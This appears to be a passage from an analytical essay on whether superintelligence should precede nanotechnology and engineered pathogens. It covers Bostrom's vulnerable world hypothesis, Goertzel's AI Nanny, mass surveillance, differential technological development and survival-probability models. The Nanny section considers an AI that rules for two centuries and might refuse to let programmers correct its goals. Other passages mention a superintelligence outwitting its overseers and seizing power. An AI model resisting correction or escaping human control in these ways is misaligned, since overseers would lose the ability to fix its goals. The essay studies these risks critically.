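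Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asked what would have happened if Szilard had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. A superintelligent adviser would face the same problem when warning the world about an easily made pathogen.

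Suppose the government then bans nuclear physics. Dismissed students would start guessing at the reason, and scientists abroad would make the discovery on their own. Confiscating the materials would not work well either, since glass and metal are everywhere. In what Bostrom called the optimistic version, attackers destroy many cities, the survivors abandon the remaining ones, and the authorities execute people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, society breaks down until nobody can build a bomb. If civilisation recovers, the danger returns as soon as people relearn how to make glass and generate electricity.

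Very few people would need to want this destruction for it to happen. Bostrom called people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual", and he thought it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. By definition, the threat of punishment does not stop them. He estimated that halving their number would reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. A pathogen that could kill billions from one release would require only one group of attackers. He thought civilisation would probably not last more than a few years if five semi-skilled people could make such a pathogen in a year.

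Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this example. It holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he called the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- No global institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake.
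- People and states have a wide range of motives, including some very destructive ones.

By devastation he meant the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Humanity could recover from this, so the hypothesis could be true even if none of the technologies was an existential risk. He claimed that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis was false, but he did not claim that it was true.

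He proposed two general remedies: extremely effective preventive policing for weapons that individuals can use, and strong global governance for weapons that states have reason to use. He mentioned Drexler's kind of nanotechnology as a possible source of the latter. Engineered pathogens might need both, because a single country that refused to police its laboratories could endanger everyone.

To illustrate intensive policing, Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI programs would analyse the recordings as they came in. If something looked suspicious, a human officer would watch and might send a drone or the police. He calculated that if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, states could monitor everyone for less than 1 per cent of world output.

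This system needs AI that can recognise suspicious behaviour, but not superintelligence. Bostrom thought states could already protect themselves against a considerable share of easily made weapons if they fully used existing technology. If he was right, people could get much of the protection without superintelligence, which would make premise 3 a weaker reason for building one first.

Phil Torres was more pessimistic about governments, arguing in a 2018 chapter on superintelligence and governance that states may be unable to contain dangerous technologies once many people have them. In that case, human policing would fail when it was most needed, and a superintelligence would look like a better candidate for the job. Whether human policing would fail probably varies by weapon, depending on how long an attack takes to prepare, whether anyone can see the preparations, and whether they look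 different from legitimate work. A pathogen might be especially hard to police, since a laboratory making one could look much like a laboratory developing a vaccine.

Even governments capable of this kind of policing might start too late. Bostrom thought a system like the Panopticon would take many years to build, while in a bad case the warning might come only hours or days before an attack. The system would therefore have to exist before the weapon did. The order of inventions matters because a superintelligence that arrived first could have the protection ready. If it arrived a year after an easily made doomsday virus, everyone might already be dead.

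### The AI Nanny

An AI less intelligent than a superintelligence might also take control. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed such a system to keep the world safe while people worked out how to create a superintelligence properly. He thought small groups would be able to do more and more damage with fewer resources, and that people could neither stop technology from advancing nor monitor it well enough.

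The Nanny would be as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, which Goertzel considered only mildly superhuman. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge number of robots. Its goals would include ending disease and scarcity and preventing any technology that threatened its work. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, rapidly becoming more intelligent, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

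Goertzel's order differs from the one Yudkowsky had planned. A limited AI, the Nanny, would come first, and nanotechnology, synthetic biology and full superintelligence would wait until the Nanny or its successor judged them safe. The plan therefore does not assume that superintelligence is no more dangerous if it arrives early, but it does require a machine that can rule the world for up to two centuries and then give up power.

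Goertzel more or less agreed with the objection that his plan would require a world government. Either the most powerful governments would have to cooperate much more closely than they do now, or one party would have to install the Nanny without asking anybody else. He hoped that cooperation would become easier once leaders understood the danger. The same hope was disappointed in the case of nuclear disarmament, which leaves the unilateral route as the more realistic one, but rival states could see an attempt at it as an act of war.

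Another objection was that programmers could not specify the Nanny's goals precisely, and that it might refuse to let them correct a mistake. Goertzel called this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". He wanted to give the Nanny the goal of staying open to suggestions that it had misunderstood its other goals, but he admitted that it might misunderstand that goal too. He thought people should compare the plan with the alternatives rather than with perfect safety.

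Critics doubted that a Nanny would be much easier to make safe than a superintelligence. According to LessWrong's encyclopaedia entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that building a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of building a friendly AI. Goertzel had already rejected the stronger claim that a Nanny would be harder to build. He believed the hardest problem was keeping an AI's goals stable while it repeatedly redesigned itself, and the Nanny would not redesign itself in this way.

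He had a point about redesign, but much of the difficulty remains. The Nanny would have to predict what a strong majority of humanity would oppose, and decide which inventions were too dangerous to allow. It would also be powerful enough that a serious error in its goals could be permanent. By 2015 Goertzel expected superintelligent systems to leave their explicit goals behind as they modified themselves. If so, the plan's safety depends on the Nanny's inhibition against modifying itself, which would have to last for up to 200 years.

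### Surveillance and tyranny

A system that can stop anyone from building a weapon can also stop people from doing many other things. Bostrom set out this objection himself. Surveillance on this scale could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority interfere in every part of life. People who knew that everything they said was recorded might stop saying anything unusual. A world government would also be a single point of failure. If a bad ideology or a special interest captured it, no other country would be left to show a better way to live.

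Advanced AI might make this worse by removing one of the limits on tyrants. A ruler who kills a large part of the population today risks a revolt and a ruined economy. Bostrom imagined a state in which an AI police force could suppress any resistance and robots could replace the workers. He added that such a ruler might have less reason to kill, since the police would already keep the ruler in power and automation would make the country rich.

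The objection concerns existential risk, not just privacy, because a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would itself be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. Control would therefore reduce one existential risk while increasing another. In 2002 Bostrom thought a permanent halt to human progress was much less likely than sudden extinction, but he was not estimating the risks of a world that had deliberately built the means to enforce permanent rule.

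In 2019 he offered several replies, while leaving open whether the benefits outweighed the dangers. He suggested that governments could build the system and leave most of it switched off until an emergency, though he accepted the risk that someone could later turn it on for bad reasons. He also proposed a design he called "structured transparency", in which several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and officials would see only the information they needed. Finally, he argued that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a much worse one begun in a panic, because people might accept almost anything after a few cities had been destroyed.

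That last reply is the most convincing, because governments tend to expand their powers in a crisis. But it assumes that careful people keep control of the careful project. Requiring several parties to give permission would help with this as long as humans run the system, but it would do little against a superintelligence that could outwit or overpower them all. People would then have to rely on the superintelligence's goals.

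Goertzel thought this was less frightening than relying on human rulers. He argued that the saying that power corrupts describes human psychology, and that an AI built to pursue certain goals has no reason to become greedy. This is a fair answer to the fear that a good machine would turn bad once it had power, but it does not help if the goals were wrong from the start or if the people who installed the machine chose them to serve themselves.

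### Who would control nanotechnology

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom expected the superintelligence to quickly develop mature molecular manufacturing itself. Its arrival would therefore not avoid nanotechnology, although the argument is often presented as a choice between facing nanotechnology and avoiding it. The benefits he promised also depended on the technology, since he wrote that a superintelligence "equipped with advanced nanotechnology" could eliminate disease and poverty.

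His list of what molecular manufacturing would make possible includes several things that people already feared from nanotechnology: advanced weaponry that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely, a fleet of space probes that copy themselves, and fine-grained control of human moods and motives. Bostrom later wrote that almost nothing short of re-engineering human nature worldwide would remove the apocalyptic residual. Control of moods and motives might be able to do that, but many people would consider it a worse intrusion than camera surveillance.

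Building superintelligence first would change who controlled nanotechnology. It would not prevent the technology from being developed, and might bring it sooner. This is consistent with Bostrom's wording in 2003, which named the danger as misuse by "humans". If nanotechnology came first, governments, companies and eventually small groups would have it until superintelligence arrived. If superintelligence came first, an aligned one might keep the dangerous designs to itself and give people only machines that they could not turn into weapons. An unaligned one would have the same tools and no reason to avoid using them to cause harm.

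So premise 3 requires a superintelligence that has good goals and can keep nanotechnology away from people who would misuse it, including the people who built the superintelligence. A machine that gave its owners whatever designs they asked for could leave the world in much the same danger as before, except that the designs would arrive faster and work better.

It also matters whether there is only one superintelligence. Bostrom wrote that the first would "quite possibly" have no rival, which is a guess about how far ahead its builders would be. If two hostile governments each had one at about the same time, neither machine could simply forbid the other side to build weapons. Each could design nanoweapons for its own government better than human engineers could, and the two countries would be in the arms race Gubrud had described. To avoid a war, the two machines or their governments would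 have to reach an agreement, and each side would have to be able to check that the other was keeping it.

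## Differential technological development: choosing the order of inventions

The case for building superintelligence early is one application of a more general policy called differential technological development, which also covers vaccines and sensors. The policy is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. Bostrom introduced it in 2002, arguing that bans cannot reliably stop profitable technologies, but that people can still affect how fast a technology develops and perhaps which of several arrives first.

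The policy aims to shorten the time between the arrival of a weapon and the arrival of a defence against it. Suppose the weapon will arrive in ten years and the defence in fifteen, leaving the world vulnerable for five years. Delaying the weapon by two years and bringing the defence forward by three closes the gap, even though people still invent both. A ban can therefore be worth having even if it delays the weapon by only two years.

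Bostrom wanted defences against nanotechnology to be in place before many independent powers could attack with it. He stressed the number of powers because a secret or technology that many share is extremely hard to keep from spreading further. For biotechnology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay the development and spread of biological weapons for as long as possible.

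The biological list is much easier to act on. Everything on it already exists in some form and helps against natural disease, so a government can pay for it without believing any forecast about engineered pathogens. An active shield would have to defend against machines that nobody has built. Its designers would probably also have to work out in detail how those machines could attack, and an attacker would want that knowledge.

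The idea of speeding up defence is much older than Bostrom's name for it. More than two thousand years ago, followers of the Chinese philosopher Mozi helped besieged cities defend themselves, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

### A technology that belongs on both lists

Bostrom then turned to technologies that could protect against many threats at once, beginning with superintelligence. He added intelligence augmentation, information technology and surveillance, which could make people cleverer or make regulations easier to enforce. He conceded in a note that dictators could misuse surveillance and that cleverer criminals would be better at crime, but thought these technologies were worth promoting on balance. He favoured the writer David Brin's proposal that citizens should be able to watch the surveillance agencies.

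Superintelligence fits awkwardly on this list. In the same paper, Bostrom ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the ways intelligent life might suddenly end, so a policy of slowing dangerous technologies would seem to apply to it. The philosopher Gregor Betz's *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), a map of the arguments in Bostrom's later book, lists the principle as support for slowing the development of superintelligent machines.

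Bostrom remarked in 2002 that the dangers of superintelligence are ones "that we will have to face at some point no matter what". If that is true, delaying superintelligence does not avoid them.

Bostrom thought that people would probably have to face nanotechnology at some point too, yet he wanted to slow its dangerous uses, so the inevitability of superintelligence cannot be the only reason to develop it first. The argument also depends on superintelligence protecting people from nanotechnology, and not the other way round. If people found another way to make nanotechnology safe, such as a treaty that every country obeyed, the order would matter much less.

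A risk that we must face eventually may become smaller if we wait. In his 2026 working paper, Bostrom compared humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Such a patient may need the operation eventually but still be right to wait if a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

"Superintelligence" is probably too broad a category for this policy. The protection would come from an aligned superintelligence and much of the danger from an unaligned one. Research that makes AI systems more capable brings both closer, while alignment research makes it more likely that people get an aligned one. Applying the principle to each kind of research separately would mean speeding up work on alignment and, if possible, slowing down work on capabilities until alignment had caught up. Bostrom's answer therefore shows that the principle does not automatically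 count against superintelligence, but not that people should hurry to build one.

### The completion conjecture

Bostrom returned to the policy in chapter 14 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He began by noting that scientists often object to funding cuts on the grounds that somebody else will do the research anyway. Almost nobody makes this objection to funding increases, he noticed, although by the same reasoning a country could save its money and let researchers abroad do the work.

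He thought self-interest might explain the double standard, but he also described a situation in which such a standard makes sense for a country. Suppose a technology gives a small benefit to the country that develops it and does greater harm to the world. If the harm will happen whoever develops the technology, even a fairly altruistic government may decide to take the benefit. Each government may be right that holding back alone would change nothing, but they could all be better off if they all held back. An AI developer who expects its rivals to build superintelligence anyway is in a similar position.

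For the sake of argument, Bostrom granted the assumption behind the objection, which he called the "technological completion conjecture". The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological efforts effectively cease, people will obtain all the important basic capabilities that any possible technology could provide. *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, traces the idea to several of his publications, including the 2009 paper *The future of humanity*. The entry gives a stronger version, which covers every capability the laws of physics allow.

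The conjecture is a more careful form of the order argument's first premise, but it is very hard to test because it gives no dates. No one had built an assembler by 2020, which counts heavily against Yudkowsky's forecast but not at all against the conjecture.

Bostrom gave two reasons why steering technological development would not be futile even if the conjecture were true. First, research might effectively cease before people had developed everything, which he thought especially relevant to existential risk. Second, a technology's consequences depend on when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, and people can influence all of these even if they can't prevent its arrival.

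### The preferred order in 2014

Under the heading "Preferred order of arrival", Bostrom called the effect of superintelligence on existential risk ambivalent, whereas he had earlier presented it mainly as a protective technology. Creating it would be a substantial risk in itself but would reduce many others. A superintelligence could take measures against asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, or help people settle in space so that no such event could kill everyone. It would cause fewer accidents than humans do with new technologies. If it formed a singleton, it would also end wars and technology races.

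His list of dangerous technologies had grown since 2003. It now included synthetic biology as well as molecular nanotechnology, along with climate engineering and tools for social control that might make tyranny easier. In 2002 he had seen a strong case for vigorously pursuing surveillance, but by 2014 he considered advances in surveillance and lie detection ambivalent too, because the methods that help governments suppress terrorists might also let a totalitarian regime last forever.

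Bostrom's reasoning about order was the same as before, though he added that there could be a case for hastening superintelligence even if it were the riskiest technology of all. He now stated a condition he had left out in 2003, that the risk from superintelligence is the same whenever people create it. He saw "several quite strong reasons" to think that the risk would fall significantly over a few decades. Researchers had only recently recognised what he called the control problem, which is how to make sure that a superintelligence does what its makers intend. They had come up with most of the best ideas in the previous decade or so, some of them while he was writing the book. If the problem turned out to be very hard, useful progress might continue for a century or more. He considered this a very strong argument against an extremely early arrival.

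More time might also help by allowing general conditions to improve. Violence might decline, countries might cooperate more, and people might become better at thinking about remote and unfamiliar risks. Bostrom left it to readers to decide how optimistic to be about these trends. This seems a weaker reason for delay than allowing more research on the control problem, because the trends can reverse, while the research addresses the danger directly. But neither improvement comes from time alone, and ten extra years in which hardly anybody worked on alignment would make superintelligence only slightly safer.

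Bostrom accepted that delaying superintelligence would give other catastrophes more time to happen, but he thought delay might still be better, particularly if the risks of superintelligence were much larger than those of other new technologies. So in the book where he made the order argument most fully, he no longer treated it as a sufficient reason to hurry.

### Order and pace

In the same chapter, Bostrom imagined a "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything. It would make no real difference, because every event would keep its place relative to the others. Changes in the pace of technology matter when some things speed up more than others. The order argument concerns the gap between the arrival of superintelligence and that of the other dangerous technologies, which people can change by speeding up or slowing down the development of either.

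The table gives an invented example in which nanotechnology would otherwise arrive five years before superintelligence.

| Policy | Superintelligence arrives in | Nanotechnology arrives in | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 25 years | 20 years | Nanotechnology |
| Hurry superintelligence | 15 years | 20 years | Superintelligence |
| Slow nanotechnology | 25 years | 30 years | Superintelligence |
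| Slow both, nanotechnology more | 35 years | 40 years | Superintelligence |

The last three policies all put superintelligence first by five years, so the order alone gives no reason to prefer one of them. But alignment researchers have 15 years under the first of the three and 35 under the last. If their work makes superintelligence safer, hurrying is the worst of the three ways to put superintelligence first.

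Bostrom's 2003 conclusion that superintelligence should come "as soon as possible" therefore does not follow from the order alone. It also depends on the claim that people cannot slow the other technologies enough, or could do so only by sacrificing too much. Yudkowsky made this claim openly in 2000. Bostrom could not make it so easily, because the policy he proposed in 2002 assumed that people can delay dangerous technologies to some extent.

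Hurrying superintelligence also improves the order only if the technologies would otherwise arrive close together. If superintelligence is already likely to come first by a wide margin, bringing it forward by another five years does nothing to improve the order. That may well be true of Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, which has made much less progress than AI since 2000. It is harder to say for pathogens, because biology has no single invention like the assembler whose date could be compared with that of superintelligence.

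Bostrom had drawn much of this distinction by 2014. He wrote that if natural hazards and other hazards unrelated to new technology are small, it may not matter much whether superintelligence comes sooner or later, as long as it comes before the other dangerous technologies. This was from what he called the impersonal perspective, which counts everyone equally whenever they live, including people who will exist only if humanity survives. The person-affecting perspective counts only the interests of people who already exist or will exist whatever anyone decides. On that view, a thirty-year delay matters a great deal because many of those people will die in the meantime.

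Bostrom took the person-affecting perspective in 2026. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and a superintelligence might have saved many of them. This is a serious reason for developing superintelligence quickly, but it would be just as strong if nanotechnology and engineered pathogens posed no danger.

Even then, he did not always recommend launching as soon as possible. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best plan was to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, which he summed up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warned that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

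Betz reconstructed an argument from the 2014 book for starting AI research early. It holds that society will prepare seriously for superintelligence only once a large research effort is under way. An effort that begins earlier has less advanced technology to work with, so it takes longer and leaves more time to prepare. Betz presented this as an objection to slowing AI, but it supports starting early and then progressing slowly. It also has little force now that companies are spending enormous sums on AI research.

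Yudkowsky, who once wanted superintelligence built before nanotechnology, now favours a very slow pace. He and Nate Soares called in 2025 for a global ban on advanced AI. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* rejects "now or never" as a false choice and points out that medical research can continue without superintelligence. Bostrom understands them to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

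If people stopped work on AI for fifty years and did nothing about other dangerous technologies, some of those would probably arrive before superintelligence. Supporters of a long delay can answer that superintelligence is so much more dangerous than the others that the order hardly matters, or that governments should restrain the other technologies as well. Governments that can enforce a worldwide ban on AI might also be able to control assemblers, although a laboratory that makes pathogens is easier to hide than a very large data centre.

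### Who could steer

Bostrom wrote in 2002 that "we" can affect the rate at which technologies develop, but that the extent depends on how one defines "we". If all the governments with advanced laboratories acted together, they could change that rate a great deal. A single charity or company might shift the date of an invention by months, or only change who develops it first.

The history of invention suggests that effort and attention affect when technologies arrive, since some appear centuries after they become possible. Paper lanterns that fly on hot air probably existed before the year 200, but nobody flew in a balloon until 1783. Manufacturers had wheels and suitcases long before they put wheels on suitcases in the 1970s. However, nobody was racing to build a wheeled suitcase. Speeding up a similarly neglected defence may be fairly easy, but slowing a weapon that several governments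 want is likely to be much harder.

A funder who wants to change the order has to predict both which technologies are dangerous and what else the money will speed up. When Open Philanthropy (2015) was investigating global catastrophic risks, its staff, including research analyst Nick Beckstead, discussed with Bostrom the risks and benefits of faster progress in different areas of science. Such judgments are easy to get wrong. A funder who read the mousepox researchers' proposal, for instance, could hardly have guessed that the result would make people worry about smallpox.

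*Differential technology development*, a 2022 paper by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, adapted the idea for governments, charities and companies. It proposed delaying technologies that increase risk and favouring ones that reduce it, which it divided into three kinds. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, protect against the harm another technology does. Safety technologies, such as a mechanism that would stop a machine from copying itself, make the dangerous technology itself less harmful. Substitutes, such as solar panels in place of coal-fired power stations, do the same job at lower risk.

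*Differential technology development* cites as a precedent the preference that governments and others have given to low-emission technologies. This shows that deliberate policy can favour one technology over another on a large scale, but it makes the principle look easier to apply than it is. Scientists could measure the harm from fossil fuels. A solar panel also gives its buyer electricity as well as protecting the climate, whereas a government that wants a decisive weapon will not accept a harmless substitute.

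Sandbrink and colleagues concluded that people can sometimes foresee the effects of technologies and can sometimes change their relative timing. This gives little support to developing superintelligence first, because it is unusually hard to foresee whether a superintelligence would protect people or destroy them. They also considered their principle especially promising for reducing the risks of AI and synthetic biology. They therefore treated AI as one of the sources of danger, whereas Bostrom had introduced superintelligence in 2002 as protection against other dangers.

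Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, departed further from the superintelligence-first strategy in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called his approach "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, though the "d" could also stand for "decentralised" or "differential". He wanted to speed up technologies that favour defence, such as those that clean indoor air to guard against pandemics or improve computer security, and he preferred ones that work without a powerful central authority. The version of the superintelligence-first strategy most likely to work requires a singleton, and Buterin's programme is largely an attempt to avoid one.

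Better defences of this kind would make each year without superintelligence safer, which would weaken the case for hurrying. They would also be useful even if nobody ever built an aligned superintelligence. The main doubt about them comes from Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, because someone might invent a cheap weapon that cleaner air, secure computers and other defences could not adequately stop.

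In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, published by the research organisation Forethought in 2025, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt applied similar thinking within AI. They proposed speeding up particular applications, including tools that help people understand what is happening, reach agreements, or deal with specific dangers such as new pathogens. These tools do not need to be superintelligent, and they should come before the most dangerous AI so that people can use them to prepare for it.

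Forethought had a reason to divide AI up in this way. Its *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warned that very rapid progress in AI could produce new destructive technologies together with tools for "unprecedented levels of coordination", and could allow whoever controls superintelligence to seize power. If all this happens within a few years, knowing that superintelligence came before nanotechnology may not help much. It would be more useful to know whether people could detect a new pathogen before someone could make it.

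The same general-purpose model may have both protective and harmful uses, which makes it difficult to develop one before the other. A company that improves a model's ability to recognise dangerous pathogens may also make it better at designing them. Giving trusted laboratories access first, or funding the tool's rapid introduction in hospitals, might still favour the protective use, but these measures change who uses a capability more than when it arrives.

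Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, treated the supply of safety as a recurring problem that arises with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and geoengineering as well as with artificial superintelligence. If he is right, people will have to keep choosing which technologies to speed up and which to slow for as long as they keep inventing. Developing superintelligence first was attractive partly because one success might relieve them of that task. The alternatives do not depend on any single machine being trustworthy, but governments and funders would have to keep making good choices, with no obvious end.

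## Calculating which order is safer

Bostrom's 2003 comparison of facing two risks with facing one settles which order is safer only if superintelligence is equally dangerous in both orders. Otherwise, the answer depends on how large each risk is and how it changes over time. The worked examples use illustrative figures because nobody knows the real ones, but they can still show which disagreements matter.

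### Two orders compared

The comparison needs four probabilities:

- *s* is the chance that superintelligence ends in catastrophe if it comes first.
- *s*′ is the chance that it ends in catastrophe if it comes after nanotechnology.
- *r* is the chance of a catastrophe from nanotechnology without a superintelligence to prevent it.
- *r*∗ is what remains of that chance once an aligned superintelligence exists.

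Humanity has to get through both technologies in either order, so its chance of survival is a product of two terms:

- Superintelligence first: (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*∗)
- Nanotechnology first: (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*′)

Suppose that *s* is 20 per cent, *r* is 10 per cent and *r*∗ is 1 per cent. If superintelligence is just as dangerous later, *s*′ is also 20 per cent. Developing superintelligence first then gives a 79.2 per cent chance of survival (0.80 × 0.99), and developing nanotechnology first gives 72 per cent (0.90 × 0.80), so superintelligence first is safer, as the 2003 argument holds. But if people use the extra time well and *s*′ falls to 10 per cent, nanotechnology first gives 81 per cent and becomes the safer order.

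The two orders are equally safe when *s*′ is 12 per cent. The result in this example therefore depends on premise 5, that superintelligence is no more dangerous if it comes early. Two people who agree on the other three figures could still disagree about the order if one expects the later risk to be 15 per cent and the other expects 10.

In general, developing nanotechnology first is safer if waiting lowers the risk from superintelligence by more than (1 − *s*)(*r* − *r*∗)/(1 − *r*). The table keeps *r* at 10 per cent and *r*∗ at 1 per cent and varies the danger of an early superintelligence.

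| Risk if superintelligence comes first | Nanotechnology first is safer if the later risk is below | Proportional fall needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No value is low enough | – |
| 10% | 1% | 90% |
| 20% | 12% | 40% |
| 50% | 45% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 2.5% |
| 95% | 94.5% | 0.5% |

The more dangerous superintelligence is, the smaller the improvement in its safety needed to justify waiting. If it had a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone, humanity would have only a 5 per cent chance of survival for nanotechnology to threaten, so even slightly better odds would be worth more than protection from nanotechnology. If the risk were only 5 per cent, superintelligence should come first even if waiting would make it perfectly safe. Under the formula, hastening superintelligence can therefore be justified even if it is the riskiest technology, as Bostrom also allowed in 2014, but a very high risk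 makes the case for doing so much easier to defeat.

A large enough risk from nanotechnology also makes superintelligence first the safer order, whatever *s*′ is. With *s* at 20 per cent, this happens once *r* exceeds 20.8 per cent. This helps to explain why Yudkowsky was in such a hurry in 1999. With his 70 per cent risk from nanotechnology and a 50 per cent risk from superintelligence, the chance of survival is 49.5 per cent if superintelligence comes first and at most 30 per cent if nanotechnology does, even if the extra years would make AI perfectly safe.

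The quality of the protection matters less here. If an aligned superintelligence left a 5 per cent risk from nanotechnology instead of 1 per cent, the break-even value of *s*′ would rise from 12 to 15.6 per cent. If it gave no protection, the two orders would be equally safe when *s*′ equalled *s*, and any benefit from waiting would make it safer to develop nanotechnology first.

Nothing guarantees that *s*′ is lower than *s*. Nanotechnology might make computers much faster, for instance, and so let people build a superintelligence that they understand less well. If *s*′ were 30 per cent, developing nanotechnology first would give only 63 per cent.

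### State risk and step risk

The formula treats the risk from nanotechnology as a single number, but that number depends on how long people have to live with nanotechnology before a superintelligence can help. Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. Asteroids and nuclear weapons both pose state risks, since every additional year brings another chance of disaster. People take a step risk once, when they go through a transition, and creating the first superintelligence is the usual example. Toby Ord calls this a transition risk in his 2020 book *The Precipice*.

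In Bostrom's comparison with a heart patient, the daily chance of a fatal attack is the state risk and the danger of the operation is the step risk. People should leave a dangerous state quickly, but taking a dangerous step sooner does not make it safer. Building superintelligence is a dangerous step that might also end a dangerous state. A year of waiting adds to the state risk but may reduce the step risk if people use the year to prepare.

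Nanotechnology involves both kinds, since there might be a crisis when a laboratory first builds an assembler, and the vulnerable period would follow. If the danger in that period is 1 per cent a year, the earlier figure of 10 per cent for *r* corresponds to about ten years. If superintelligence followed nanotechnology after only two years, *r* would be about 2 per cent. In the original example, nanotechnology first would then be as safe if *s*′ were 19.2 per cent, only slightly lower than *s*. So a short wait in the "wrong" order may do little harm, and asking how long people should wait can be more useful than asking which technology should come first.

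### How long to wait

Let *d* be the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from everything except superintelligence. Let *s*(*T*) be the chance of catastrophe if people launch a superintelligence after *T* years. If a successful launch ends all the other risks, humanity's chance of survival is

exp(−*dT*) × (1 − *s*(*T*)).

The first factor is the chance of getting through the wait, and the other is the chance that the launch succeeds. Waiting raises the product for as long as

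−*s*′(*T*)/(1 − *s*(*T*)) > *d*.

Here *s*′(*T*) is the derivative of *s*(*T*), the rate at which the risk changes, whereas in the two-order comparison *s*′ meant the later risk. The left side is the proportional increase in the chance of success from waiting a little longer. If another year would raise that chance from 80 to 81 per cent, the proportional increase is 1.25 per cent, so waiting is worthwhile unless the background risk for that year is higher than about 1.25 per cent. If premise 5 is exactly right, the derivative is zero, and even a tiny background risk is a reason to launch at once.

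Suppose that *s*(*T*) = 0.3·exp(−*T*/20), so the risk starts at 30 per cent and falls by about a twentieth of its value each year. The best wait is about 41 years if the background risk is 0.2 per cent a year, and about 12 years if it is 1 per cent. If it is above roughly 2.1 per cent, it is best not to wait. The table gives humanity's chance of survival for three launch dates and three levels of background risk.

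| Launch after | Background risk 0.2% a year | 1% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 12 years | 81.6% | 74.1% | 58.3% |
| 41 years | 88.6% | 63.8% | 28.1% |

Misjudging the background risk is harmful in either direction. People who waited 41 years believing the risk was 0.2 per cent, when it was really 1 per cent, would have a worse chance than if they had launched immediately. People who overestimated the risk and so launched after 12 years would lose seven percentage points.

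The argument about order assumes that the background risk changes over time. Suppose it is 0.2 per cent a year until nanotechnology arrives in year 20, and 2.5 per cent a year afterwards. With the same *s*(*T*), the best plan is to launch superintelligence just before nanotechnology arrives, which gives a survival chance of about 85 per cent. Launching at once gives 70 per cent, and waiting until year 41 gives about 55 per cent. In this case, superintelligence should come first, but not as soon as possible. The plan requires people to know when nanotechnology will arrive, and Yudkowsky's forecasts show how badly they can misjudge that.

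### Models of risk and growth

According to a footnote in Bostrom's 2026 working paper, Binder published a minimal model of this trade-off in 2021. In that model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of improvement in safety equals the background risk, the same rule as above. The model has only two outcomes, success and extinction, so it treats all successes as equally good and leaves out futures worse than extinction.

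Under these assumptions, if the danger of superintelligence falls by about 10 per cent a year and the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, a cautious planner should launch when the danger has fallen to about 1 per cent. But a government may base its decision on the risk to its own survival instead. If it puts its yearly chance of destruction by a rival at 1 per cent, it should launch when the danger is about 9 per cent, even though humanity would do better to wait. A new safety technique that lowered the danger from 12 to 5 per cent could therefore lead that government to launch far too early for everyone else.

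The model also implies that people should eventually launch superintelligence, however dangerous it is, if it has any chance of success. A constant yearly risk makes extinction certain, so any such gamble is better than waiting forever. This conclusion assumes that the background risk never fades. If the risk began at 0.2 per cent a year and halved every fifty years, humanity would have about an 87 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely without superintelligence. Slow progress on vaccines, treaties and other defences could therefore make the gamble unnecessary.

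In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) study whether economic growth could make the background risk fade. They start from the claim, which they trace to Ord and others, that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which technology has made civilisation able to destroy itself and civilisation will either become secure or perish. They first analyse state risk alone, then add policy, and then turn to transition risk.

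An earlier version from 2020, by Aschenbrenner alone, describes a dangerous phase in which people are advanced enough to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. In Bostrom's summary, faster growth can shorten this phase and raise the chance of long-run survival, even if it increases near-term risk. The mechanism comes from work by the economist Charles Jones, who described safety as a luxury good. Once people are rich, another car or holiday adds little to their lives, but another year of life is still worth a lot, so they spend a larger share of their income on staying alive.

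This gives a reason for haste that does not require superintelligence. It is less helpful for choosing an order, because a richer society can also develop weapons faster. It also assumes that a rich society can buy safety, which seems reasonable for vaccines and laboratory monitoring, but perhaps not for protection against every weapon.

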